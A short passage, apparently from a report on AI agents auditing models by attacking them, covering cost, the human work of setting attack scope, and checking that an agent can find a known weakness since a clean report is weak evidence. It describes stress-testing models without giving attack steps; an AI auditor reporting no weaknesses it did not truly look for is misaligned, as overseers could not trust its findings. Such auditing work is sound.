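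If agents can do this reliably, an audit could require a few hundred dollars of computing and some days of an expert's time. People would still have to negotiate access, decide which fields a thief can change and judge whether the attacks were suitable. A report that no attack worked is weak evidence of robustness, so the auditor should also test whether the agent can find a known weakness in another model.
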